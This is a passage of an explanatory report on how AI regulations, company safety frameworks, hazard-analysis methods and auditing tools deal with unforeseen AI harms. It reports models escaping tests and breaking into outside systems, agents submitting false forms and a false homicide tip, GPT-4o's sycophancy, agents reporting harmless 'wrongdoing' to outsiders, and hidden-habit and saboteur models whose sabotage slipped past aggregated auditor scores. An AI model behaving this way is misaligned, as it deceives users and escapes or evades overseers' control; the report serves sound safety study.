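In a statement published with the final text, the experts who led the drafting also raised a concern about the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They said its staff constantly had urgent deadlines to meet, so "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They recommended a foresight unit to do that job. Without one, the AI Office will probably learn about new kinds of risk mainly from the companies it supervises.

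### The White House Accord

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. Instead, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, during training and in use. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, and the company should ensure its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls are operating, an outside auditor should assess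 whether they work, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved.

The clause about access in unintended ways is useful because it describes a result without specifying a cause. It covers a break-in whether a contractor got a setting wrong or a model found a clever way out. But the clause came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had got out of tests. Within weeks, news broke of the visa applications and the false homicide tip, and it's unclear whether the clause covers them. A model that fills in a public form is using the website much as its owners intended, even if it makes up the answers.

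The original Accord had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones that the companies agreed in December:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
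| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline. Their task is to assess whether a company's controls work, so they could approve controls that work but address the wrong risks. The internal team and the board committee have to make sure that people fix "identified issues", but this duty doesn't cover issues that nobody has identified.

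The Accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### What companies promise in writing

Most leading AI companies have frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Many of them promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to write one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these documents for SaferAI, a French non-profit. It used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33 per cent. Cohere scored lowest, at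 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

The scores were especially low on unknown risks:

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| A process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed | 10 per cent | Nine of the 12 scored zero |
| A process for finding new kinds of risk after release | 50 per cent (Meta and Cohere) | Nine scored 10 per cent or less |
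| A way to add newly found risks to the company's risk analysis | 75 per cent (Meta) | Ten scored 10 per cent or less |
| A procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model | 75 per cent (six companies) | Ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent |

Most companies therefore have a reasonably clear procedure for deciding whether to go ahead, but no written procedure for finding out whether they have overlooked something that should affect the decision.

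Even the companies that scored above zero on the first criterion offered only hints. Amazon and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, indicated that red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail, might reveal new risks. Nvidia said it may test for "emerging risks". Meta has the best process for risks that appear after release, with workshops that could add "entirely new risk domains" to its analysis. But it adds them only when a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, so it might leave out a danger from a model that could carry out only part of one.

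Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best example in the group on every criterion. If w is the weight of each criterion and m is the highest score that any company achieved on it,

best available score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₆₅m₆₅

This comes to 54 per cent, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from one another. But m is only 10 per cent for finding unlisted kinds of risk, so companies have almost nothing to borrow there. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did better. It included a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk, and described the existing categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive". The later version doesn't include the workstream.

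Some companies' rules for choosing risks also make it hard to add new ones. OpenAI and Meta include a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was already possible, and either sudden or irreversible. These criteria keep the list short, but they exclude dangers that people have only begun to suspect and can't yet measure. Cohere rejects risks from AI that acts autonomously or copies itself because it considers the research on them immature. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk doesn't mean the risk is low.

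### What the scores can show

Stelling and colleagues rated what companies promise, which can differ from what they do. OpenAI was apparently one of the nine companies that scored zero on finding unlisted risks, yet its researchers have audited real ChatGPT use for new kinds of misaligned behaviour. xAI promised to share the results of its evaluations, then released Grok 4 without the customary report. The scores also measure whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so even a company that keeps its promises may achieve little.

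The scoring also involved judgement. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third, and the criteria come from a proposal whose lead author is on the scoring team. The team disclosed its work for G42 and published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them for bias.

A score of zero therefore means that a company has made no written commitment that outsiders can hold it to, though it may still be looking for unknown risks. Such commitments now matter legally because a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The fines should encourage companies to keep their promises, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. A company could easily break a precise commitment to search for unknown risks, so it may prefer a vague one that would be hard to enforce.

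Some companies have also rewritten their frameworks. In February 2025, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give them fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind used to specify the evidence it would use to monitor a model after release, including attempts at misuse and updated analyses of threats, but its newer framework mentions only "post-market monitoring". Neither company clearly explained the changes. Anthropic had committed to pause even if its competitors did not. It removed that commitment in February 2026, but published its reasons at length. The scores are for the previous version of its policy. Companies that sign the EU's Code have to record how and why they change their frameworks, which should make it easier for the AI Office to tell whether a change is an improvement.

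### Weaknesses in how people identify risks

Better promises would help only if companies knew how to keep them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews each stage of risk management and finds several weaknesses in how people identify risks.

One problem is that companies concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and pay less attention to its circumstances, such as what it is connected to and who can use it. Before Anthropic's break-ins, for example, everyone involved knew that the models could hack but overlooked the internet connection. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a failure to apply what people already know. Correcting it ought to be fairly easy and would turn some unknown risks into known ones.

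Engineers developed the established hazard-finding techniques for more limited and predictable systems, whose parts they could examine one by one. These techniques work less well on general-purpose AI because it has too many uses and its parts interact in too many ways. Ziosi and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between AI and traditional risk management rather than as carelessness, and they don't propose a solution.

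Companies can consult published lists of AI risks and databases of past incidents, but checking a product against them mostly protects against problems that others have already encountered. Both sources can also give false confidence. A long list may look complete when it isn't, and many databases rely on voluntary reports, which favour incidents that attracted attention.

The way AI companies decide how much risk to accept also leaves out dangers they haven't listed. They mostly use capability thresholds, which require them to add safeguards when, for example, a model becomes good enough at cyberattacks. The British nuclear industry has limits on the risk of death itself, so they cover deaths from unforeseen causes too. A risk above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

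A limit on total harm would be an improvement, but engineers would still need a list of possible accidents. Before an accident happens, they estimate the total largely by adding up the expected harm from the accidents they have thought of, so any they have missed make the plant look safer than it is. The limit becomes more useful once there are real injuries to count.

Some AI companies also judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with models that are already available. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, allows it to consider competitors' models. If every company does this, each new model may add only a little risk while the total keeps rising, and no company would necessarily identify that total as a risk under its own framework.

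### Whether a duty can cover what nobody foresaw

A duty limited to foreseeable risks covers unforeseen harms that the provider should have expected. These include many of the AI surprises of 2026. The duty misses only harms that nobody in the provider's position could have foreseen, such as the effects of emergent misalignment before researchers discovered it.

For that remainder, defenders of the frameworks can reply that people don't have to name a risk in order to monitor for it and respond to it. A smoke alarm works even if nobody predicted which appliance would catch fire. Measure 3.1, step (c) of Article 9 and the monitoring in the Code all rely on this. The reply is correct, but the protection depends heavily on speed:

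people harmed = number harmed per day × (days to notice + days to stop)

Suppose an agent does 2 million errands a day and harms one person per million errands, in a way nobody foresaw. If its developer takes ten weeks to notice, about as long as Anthropic took to find the false homicide tip, the agent will harm about 140 people. If monitoring triggers an alert in 15 minutes and staff stop the agent two and a half hours later, as happened with OpenAI's escape in September, the expected number of people harmed is about 0.2.

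None of the public frameworks limits how long a company can take to notice a problem. NIST's duty to respond starts when somebody identifies the risk, and the Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that looks less carefully will find fewer problems and so have fewer duties. The foreseeability standard reduces the incentive to look less carefully, because a company can't escape it by choosing not to think about a risk, but it doesn't help with harms that only monitoring could reveal.

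Monitoring also requires some idea of what a problem looks like, so it can miss unexpected kinds of harm. Complaints can fill part of this gap because the people affected may describe a harm that the company never thought of. NIST recommends giving users and affected communities a way to report problems, but job applicants can't report a rejection by a program if they don't know that a program rejected them.

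A company can take some precautions without foreseeing or detecting a particular harm, such as restricting what a system can reach or releasing it to a few people first. The frameworks include some precautions of this kind. NIST recommends that systems be able to "fail safely", and the Code lists gradual access as an example of a safeguard. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting the Act's requirements to how uncertain a risk is as well as how severe, which would allow stricter controls on the systems that people understand least.

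A regulator could go further and require companies to justify each power they give an agent, such as spending money or submitting forms on live websites. This would make agents slower to develop and less useful at first. But it would also have required Anthropic to explain in advance why a model doing made-up tasks should be able to submit anything to a real website.

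## Methods for imagining harms before release

People who brainstorm tend to name harms they have read about recently, so engineers and researchers have developed systematic methods to help companies identify more risks before anyone is hurt.

### Working backwards from losses

Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on aircraft, spacecraft and other complicated systems, where accidents can happen even when every part is working. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives the example of car ferries in Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The movement of the ferries triggered the devices, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. Neither the ferries nor the devices had malfunctioned. Similarly, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization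 of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard.

Suppose a company is planning a companion chatbot, a program that talks to people as a friend would, and expects many of its users to be teenagers. (The example is invented.) The analysts begin by listing losses, which can be anything that the people affected would find unacceptable:

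- L1: a teenager is injured or dies
- L2: a teenager loses friends, sleep or schooling
- L3: other people learn what a teenager said in confidence

The list is short because it contains only the harms a teenager could suffer and leaves out the far more numerous ways a chatbot could cause them.

The analysts then list hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough, and it must be something the designers can influence. A teenager's loneliness doesn't count, because the company doesn't control it. "The filter fails" doesn't count either, because it is a possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards, since gaps are hard to spot in a longer list. Three will do here:

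- H1: the chatbot encourages a user to do something dangerous (L1)
- H2: a user in distress relies on the chatbot instead of people who could help (L1, L2)
- H3: the chatbot passes on a user's secrets (L3)

Next, they draw the control structure, which sets out who or what can influence the system and what information each of them gets back:

| Controller | What it can do | What information it gets |
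|---|---|---|
| Product team | Choose which replies to reward in training | Ratings, hours of use, number of returning users |
| Safety team | Set the filter for dangerous messages | Number of messages blocked |
| Chatbot | Comfort the user, change the subject, suggest talking to somebody | The user's messages |
| Parents | Limit the hours of use | Minutes of use a day |

For every action in the middle column, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "comfort the user", they might write:

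| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taking it | The chatbot changes the subject when a user mentions being bullied |
| Taking it | The chatbot comforts a user by agreeing that all her friends are against her |
| Taking it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The chatbot offers comfort before checking whether the user is in danger |
| Stopping too soon or going on too long | The chatbot comforts a user every night for months, and she stops confiding in anybody else |

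Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could come about. In the last example, the product team has trained the chatbot to give replies that users rate highly, and a lonely girl gives top ratings to a companion that is always available. The filter blocks nothing, because none of the messages is dangerous. Her parents see 50 minutes of use a day, which is within their limit. The product team sees high ratings and a loyal user and assumes she is happy, so if she becomes suicidal, nobody who could help her will know.

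A list of component failures would miss this problem, because no component has failed. Nobody gets any information about whether users still talk to other people, which is a gap in the right-hand column of the control structure. Before anyone writes the software, the company could decide to check regularly for signs of dependence and to avoid rewarding the chatbot when teenagers keep coming back.

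This hazard was easy to find because people already worry about teenagers who depend on chatbots, but the same procedure can raise less familiar questions. In Anthropic's July 2026 test, the model could submit forms. An analyst going through the four ways would have had to consider when submitting a form could do harm, and might well have thought of forms that real people read.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems: a program that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Most of the method carried over, but they had to allow for AI systems whose role changes. The sepsis program only advises doctors, but if a hospital requires them to follow the advice, the program is effectively in control. They also added a cause of harm to the method. An update can give a system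 abilities its safeguards weren't designed for, which analysts of older machines rarely had to consider. If a company gave its chatbot a voice, for example, users might become dependent much faster. Analysts would therefore have to repeat the work after each major update. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the use of STPA on the most advanced models as recent, so there is little experience of how well it works on them.

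### Listing component failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, starts at the other end. Analysts take each part of a system, or each step of a process, and list the ways it could fail. They then score each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it would be, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it would be to detect, and multiply the scores:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

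If the chatbot's filter missed a message about self-harm, the scores might be 9, 3 and 4, which multiply to 108 out of a possible 1,000. FMEA suits this kind of failure, but it could include the girl's growing dependence only if somebody had already listed "notice dependence" as one of the chatbot's functions.

Leveson, who developed the theory behind STPA, and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Other evidence is more mixed. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students in Stuttgart were more effective with STPA than with FMEA, but took longer. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied both methods to a system that prevents car collisions and got similar results.

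The two methods also performed about equally in a study of AI image generators. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied each method to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters, and using the product. FMEA identified 47 possible failures in total, and STPA identified 47 unsafe actions. Both revealed that a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. But the same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could have carried over to the other. Each analysis of a stage took her only 10 to 12 hours, which a company could easily spare.

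### Scenarios and pre-mortems

Analysts can write scenarios without the fairly clear picture of the system that STPA and FMEA require. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell wrote several stories about the future instead of a single forecast, and one described a sharp rise in the oil price, which happened shortly afterwards. The chatbot's designers could write one story in which schools adopt it, another in which a rival copies it without the safeguards, and a third in which the company goes bankrupt and millions of teenagers suddenly lose something they consider a friend. People studying only the working product might overlook the harm in the third story.

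In a pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, a team imagines that its project has already failed badly. Each member writes down reasons for the failure before the group discusses them. A chatbot's designers, for example, might imagine a newspaper reporting, a year after release, that it has harmed thousands of teenagers. In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer explanations, with more concrete reasons, for an event they were told was certain than for one that was only possible. This doesn't prove that the explanations were better. The main benefit may be social, because an engineer who has kept quiet about a problem is now expected to mention it. Pre-mortems should therefore be especially good at finding unknown knowns, the problems that someone on the team already knows about but the team as a whole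 does not.

Stories can also mislead people about probability, so scenarios are useful for thinking of harms but not for estimating how likely they are. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a possible break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters who were asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave a higher probability than those asked about the break alone. But adding a detail can never make a story more probable. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has only about a 33 per cent chance of coming true.

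### What affected people add

People who will live with a system often know things about their own lives that its designers don't. A resident of Scunthorpe, for example, could have warned AOL that its profanity filter would block the town's name. These people may also value different things. Rismani and Shelby's team held workshops with 15 artists before analysing the image generators. Partly as a result, their list of losses included creativity, diversity and an artist's reputation, which engineers used to thinking about injuries and damaged property might not have considered.

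Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, tried to collect such views more systematically. They wrote short scenarios about AI systems that diagnose disease or select job applicants. Each system had one of five kinds of bias, such as training data that left out part of the population. Each scenario put the reader in a role such as patient, applicant, developer or employer. The participants were 251 students at two European universities, mostly in technical subjects. After an hour's lecture on AI bias and harm, each student read two scenarios and chose up to two harms for each from a list. ChatGPT answered the same questions.

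For patients, damage to health and well-being was the most common choice, or tied for it, whatever the bias, and appeared in 47 to 80 per cent of responses. For job applicants, lost opportunities were usually among the most common choices, and appeared in 72 per cent of responses when the system's developers had tested it on unrepresentative people. Less predictably, 67 per cent of the students' responses to one medical scenario included harm to the developer's own health and well-being, which Tantalaki and colleagues attribute to the strain of building such a system.

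The researchers also tested whether particular biases led people to expect particular harms. The evidence was strong for only one of the eight combinations of role and field, and weak for four others. In these five combinations, they picked out 23 links between a bias and a harm. But they checked 205 possible links with a lenient test, so about ten links would be expected by chance alone.

*ECHO* provides little evidence about what affected people can add, because most participants were probably neither seriously ill nor looking for work. They also had to choose from a fixed list, so they could not report a new kind of harm. The researchers had removed harms to society from the list because they considered them too diffuse. A company that wants to learn something new from the public should let people answer in their own words.

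### Tools that suggest harms

Several research teams have built software to help designers think of harms. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes some of the earlier tools. AHA! (2023) used language models to write examples of how a system's failures could harm different groups of people. ExploreGen (2024) generated possible uses of a technology and sorted them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. Farsight (2024) retrieved news of similar incidents while a developer was writing instructions for a model, and suggested uses, affected people and harms that the developer could edit.

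Tang and colleagues' own tool, RiskLens, matches a planned product with past incidents that might hold lessons for it. They collected 10,443 AI products from a website where companies announce them, and 2,034 incidents from a public database. A language model, GPT-4o, sorted every product and incident by eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. RiskLens then scores how relevant an incident is to a product:

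score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature and 0 if they don't, and s measures how similar their descriptions are. The βs are weights, b is a constant and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Type of technology has the largest weight, at 1.178, followed by field of use, at 1.058. If the other terms add up to −2, an incident that matches on neither feature scores 0.12, and one that matches on both scores 0.56.

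The user sees the five incidents with the highest scores. For each one, a language model writes a story of how something similar could happen with the new product and suggests precautions. For a digital wallet called Fryda, RiskLens found an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. A simpler program that looked only for similar descriptions found a dispute about the images Adobe used to train an image generator. The chatbot incident is more useful to the designers of a wallet, although it comes from a different field.

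In a test on 50 products, GPT-4o judged RiskLens's suggestion more relevant than the simpler program's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86 per cent). For products that appeared after RiskLens's training data ended, the figure was 128 out of 150 (85 per cent). However, RiskLens was trained on GPT-4o's ratings of 50,000 pairs of products and incidents, so the test partly measured how well it had learned to match GPT-4o's judgements. One of the researchers also judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent of them. This is reassuring, but people with no stake in the result would have been better judges.

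Tang and colleagues also asked 21 students and researchers with experience of AI to plan a risk assessment, then use RiskLens and revise their plans. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and clarity. One participant reported starting with a "gut feeling" and now being able to justify the ratings with evidence. But nobody else rated the plans, and there was no comparison group, so the participants might have improved their plans just as much by spending the extra time thinking.

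The participants' comments were probably more valuable than their ratings. They wanted to know whether an incident had affected vulnerable people, which country's laws applied and what safeguards were in place. The researchers added 13 features in response, and the new version beat the simpler program in 224 of 245 comparisons (91 per cent). However, they had also changed GPT-4o's judging instructions to reflect the comments, so the rise from 86 per cent may not be a real improvement.

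### New harms or familiar ones

RiskLens can only suggest incidents that have already happened, though the stories it generates may go a little further. This is a growing problem because products are changing quickly. Autonomous agents made up 1 per cent of the products in the researchers' first collection, which ended in October 2024, and 18 per cent of those they added later. The designers of early agents would have found few relevant precedents. Tools that rely on a language model's own suggestions are limited in the same way, but less so, because the model learned from what people had already written.

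STPA, scenarios and pre-mortems are more open-ended, and some of what they turn up may be new. In the 2023 study of image generators, for example, Rismani and colleagues described several failures they had not seen discussed anywhere. But even STPA would probably have missed emergent misalignment. An analyst asking when training a model on insecure code might be unsafe would think of hackers exploiting the code, not of the model praising the enslavement of humanity.

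These methods therefore mostly help people look for known kinds of harm in new products. They are still useful, because many of the AI surprises of 2026 were familiar problems that the people in charge had not connected with their own work.

Less is known about how often the predictions come true. The studies of image generators, *ECHO* and RiskLens did not compare predicted harms with what happened later. Rismani and colleagues checked their predictions against published research, and acknowledged that predictions of failures that haven't occurred are hard to validate. Leveson and Thomas come closest to a real test. They report cases in which analysts studied a system without knowing that it had had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. But they give no figures, and each case tests the analysts on only one of the many accidents the system could have had.

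A company could run a better test by sealing its list of predicted harms at release and opening it a year later. It could then calculate two figures:

share of harms predicted = harms that were on the list and occurred ÷ all harms that occurred

share of predictions that came true = harms that were on the list and occurred ÷ all harms on the list

Suppose a company lists 200 possible harms before release, and 20 kinds of harm then occur, 15 of which were on the list. The company predicted 75 per cent of the harms that occurred, but only 7.5 per cent of its predictions came true. The low second figure doesn't necessarily mean the list was poor, because the company may have prevented some of the harms on it. Vague entries, such as "users may be upset", should not count as correct predictions.

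### When the list gets too long

A longer list of risks may make people less safe. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) note in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that published lists of AI risks range from ten entries to thousands, and that this complexity could overwhelm people assessing a product. At an hour an entry, one person would need about half a year of full-time work to consider 1,000 risks, and could miss a serious danger listed among hundreds of minor problems. A company could even welcome a long list, since it could later point out that it had listed the danger.

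Piorkowski and colleagues propose letting a product's use determine which risks matter. For example, a false summary does little harm if the source is a film review but could be expensive if it is a contract. This approach would shorten most lists of risks considerably, but it works less well for unforeseen harm because people also use products in ways that nobody planned. The makers of a homework assistant might cross out all risks of emotional dependence, then find that lonely teenagers were using it as a friend.

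It may be safer to group the entries by precaution before deleting any. Cutting a test off from the internet, for example, would stop an agent from damaging outside systems in hundreds of different ways. The team then doesn't have to decide which of these is most likely, and the precaution will also prevent some that the team never listed.

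## Testing for failures nobody has named

Trying out an AI system once it exists may reveal harms that nobody would have thought to list. But people often learn less this way than they could, because most safety tests measure only what their designers decided beforehand to look for.

The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. It can miss a failure because no question triggers it, or because the marking rule doesn't cover it. Suppose a developer gives a chatbot 1,000 arithmetic problems, and a program checks only whether each final number is correct. The chatbot can still get full marks if it has begun telling every user that they are a mathematical genius.

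Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sorted 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk they cover:

| What the benchmark covers | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks, with triggers that the authors chose in advance | 170 | Offensive replies to a fixed list of prompts |
| New instances of risks that people already understand | 33 | Programs that search for new ways around a model's safeguards |
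| Risks well known in other fields but overlooked in AI safety tests | 5 | Mistakes on data unlike the training data |
| Wholly unforeseen behaviour | 2 | Several models interacting with one another |

In addition, 143 of the benchmarks rely on single exchanges, so they can't reveal a harm that builds up over a long conversation. Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative rather than precise. They searched for papers that use the word "benchmark", so they would have missed a lot of open-ended testing that goes by other names. Their review is good evidence about benchmarks but provides little evidence of how often developers look for surprises in other ways.

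Fixed tests are still worth having. They are cheap to repeat, they allow fair comparisons between models, and they catch old faults that return.

One of the two benchmarks in the last row dates from 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues had a language model write more than 150 sets of test questions. They found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them, which researchers call sycophancy. Less than three years later, none of OpenAI's formal tests detected it.

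### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

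The company checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
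| Expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |

The user trial was a weak check because OpenAI had used ratings to train the model to earn more approval, then took good ratings in the trial as a sign that the training had gone well. A model that flattered users would pass the trial because of its flattery.

The expert testers came closest to finding the problem, but they didn't name it. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to good numbers than to the testers' unease, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

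OpenAI says the released model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and some of them must have made similar requests in earnest.

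By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded quickly, but the update had reached all its users within about a day, so staff never had a chance to look for the right thing while only a few people were exposed.

The failure was only partly unforeseen. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had a section against sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance. But nobody had turned this knowledge into a test that a model had to pass before release, so the failure was an "unknown known", like many of the AI surprises of 2026.

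OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy, which should prevent a repeat. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the test results are good. This second change is more useful against unforeseen harm, because a tester can now hold up a release without having to say exactly what is wrong. The promise will be hard to keep, since vague unease will often prove unfounded and every delay costs money. Some updates will also go first to volunteers who give direct feedback.

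### Unscripted red teaming

In unscripted red teaming, a company gives people early access to a system and lets them decide what to try, because testers who follow a script repeat known attacks. The testers investigate and report anything that seems odd. Engineers then try to reproduce the behaviour and write a test for it.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, describes how more than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, tried the model, including its spoken conversations. In one recording, the model suddenly shouted "No!" and carried on in a voice like the tester's. Few people would have written a benchmark question for that, but anyone who heard it would know something had gone wrong. OpenAI added a program that stops the model if it departs from its approved voices.

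People are good at noticing strangeness of this kind, but there are never many testers and they get tired. Their instructions also influence what they find. A tester asked to extract bomb recipes has little reason to show the model a bad business plan and see whether it praises the idea. Testers acting as attackers are mostly unfriendly, so they can miss sycophancy, which appears when users are friendly. A company should therefore ask some testers to use the product for a few weeks as a lonely person or a nervous investor might.

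### Automated auditors

Language models can hold far more conversations than human testers. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses one model to test another. A researcher briefly describes a situation to explore, and an "auditor" model turns the description into a conversation with the model under test, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. A third model, the judge, scores each conversation for qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and people read the conversations with the most worrying scores.

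Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions. In some of the conversations, a model doing routine office work found evidence of wrongdoing in the company's files. Anthropic already knew that models sometimes try to report wrongdoing to outsiders, but the models also did this when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suspects the models were partly following the pattern of a whistleblower story rather than weighing the harm. In real use, an agent like this could accuse innocent people.

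The list of instructions limits what an auditor is likely to find. It had grown to 181 instructions by the time of Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), with new ones on collusion between agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. People still have to think of the situations, although they don't have to predict what the model will do in them. Another tool, "abstractive red-teaming", described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, goes a little further by searching for whole categories of user request that reliably bring out bad behaviour.

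Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how much automated auditors miss. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny having it. An investigating model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each one and then made ten guesses about the habit, one of which was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The figure fell to 30.9 per cent when the investigator also read summaries of Petri's conversations, because Petri's standard instructions mostly concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage. But Petri helped with one habit, deferring too much to users, which the investigator identified in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 of 64 without.

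The most successful investigators had a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the tested model to continue. They identified the habit in 58 per cent of runs. Even this figure may be optimistic, because the investigators were allowed ten guesses and knew there was a habit to find.

Anthropic has also tested its own procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two ordinary ones. The automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations with the models. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to study the results and identified all five correctly.

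In its own report, the auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear sabotage by the other two, and its summaries of individual conversations usually mentioned it, but the evidence disappeared when the program combined thousands of scores. If a model behaves terribly in 10 conversations out of 2,100, and each of those scores 1 instead of 0, the average rises by less than 0.005. A rare, serious harm will hardly ever show up in an average, so somebody has to read the worst conversations. An unfamiliar kind of harm would be harder to recognise than the sabotage in this trial, which the saboteurs made no attempt to hide and the researcher was specifically looking for.

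Auditors are also better at finding failures than at measuring how common they are. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri to explore situations in which agents might do serious harm, and adjusted the details until something interesting happened. They warn that a model may have shown a low rate of bad behaviour only because they didn't find the version of the situation that would bring it out.

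Petri now belongs to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so its results should be more credible to outsiders than if Anthropic controlled it. The third version can be combined with Bloom, a tool for examining one chosen behaviour in depth. Researchers could sensibly use Petri to find odd behaviour and Bloom to work out when it happens.

### Comparing a new model with the old one

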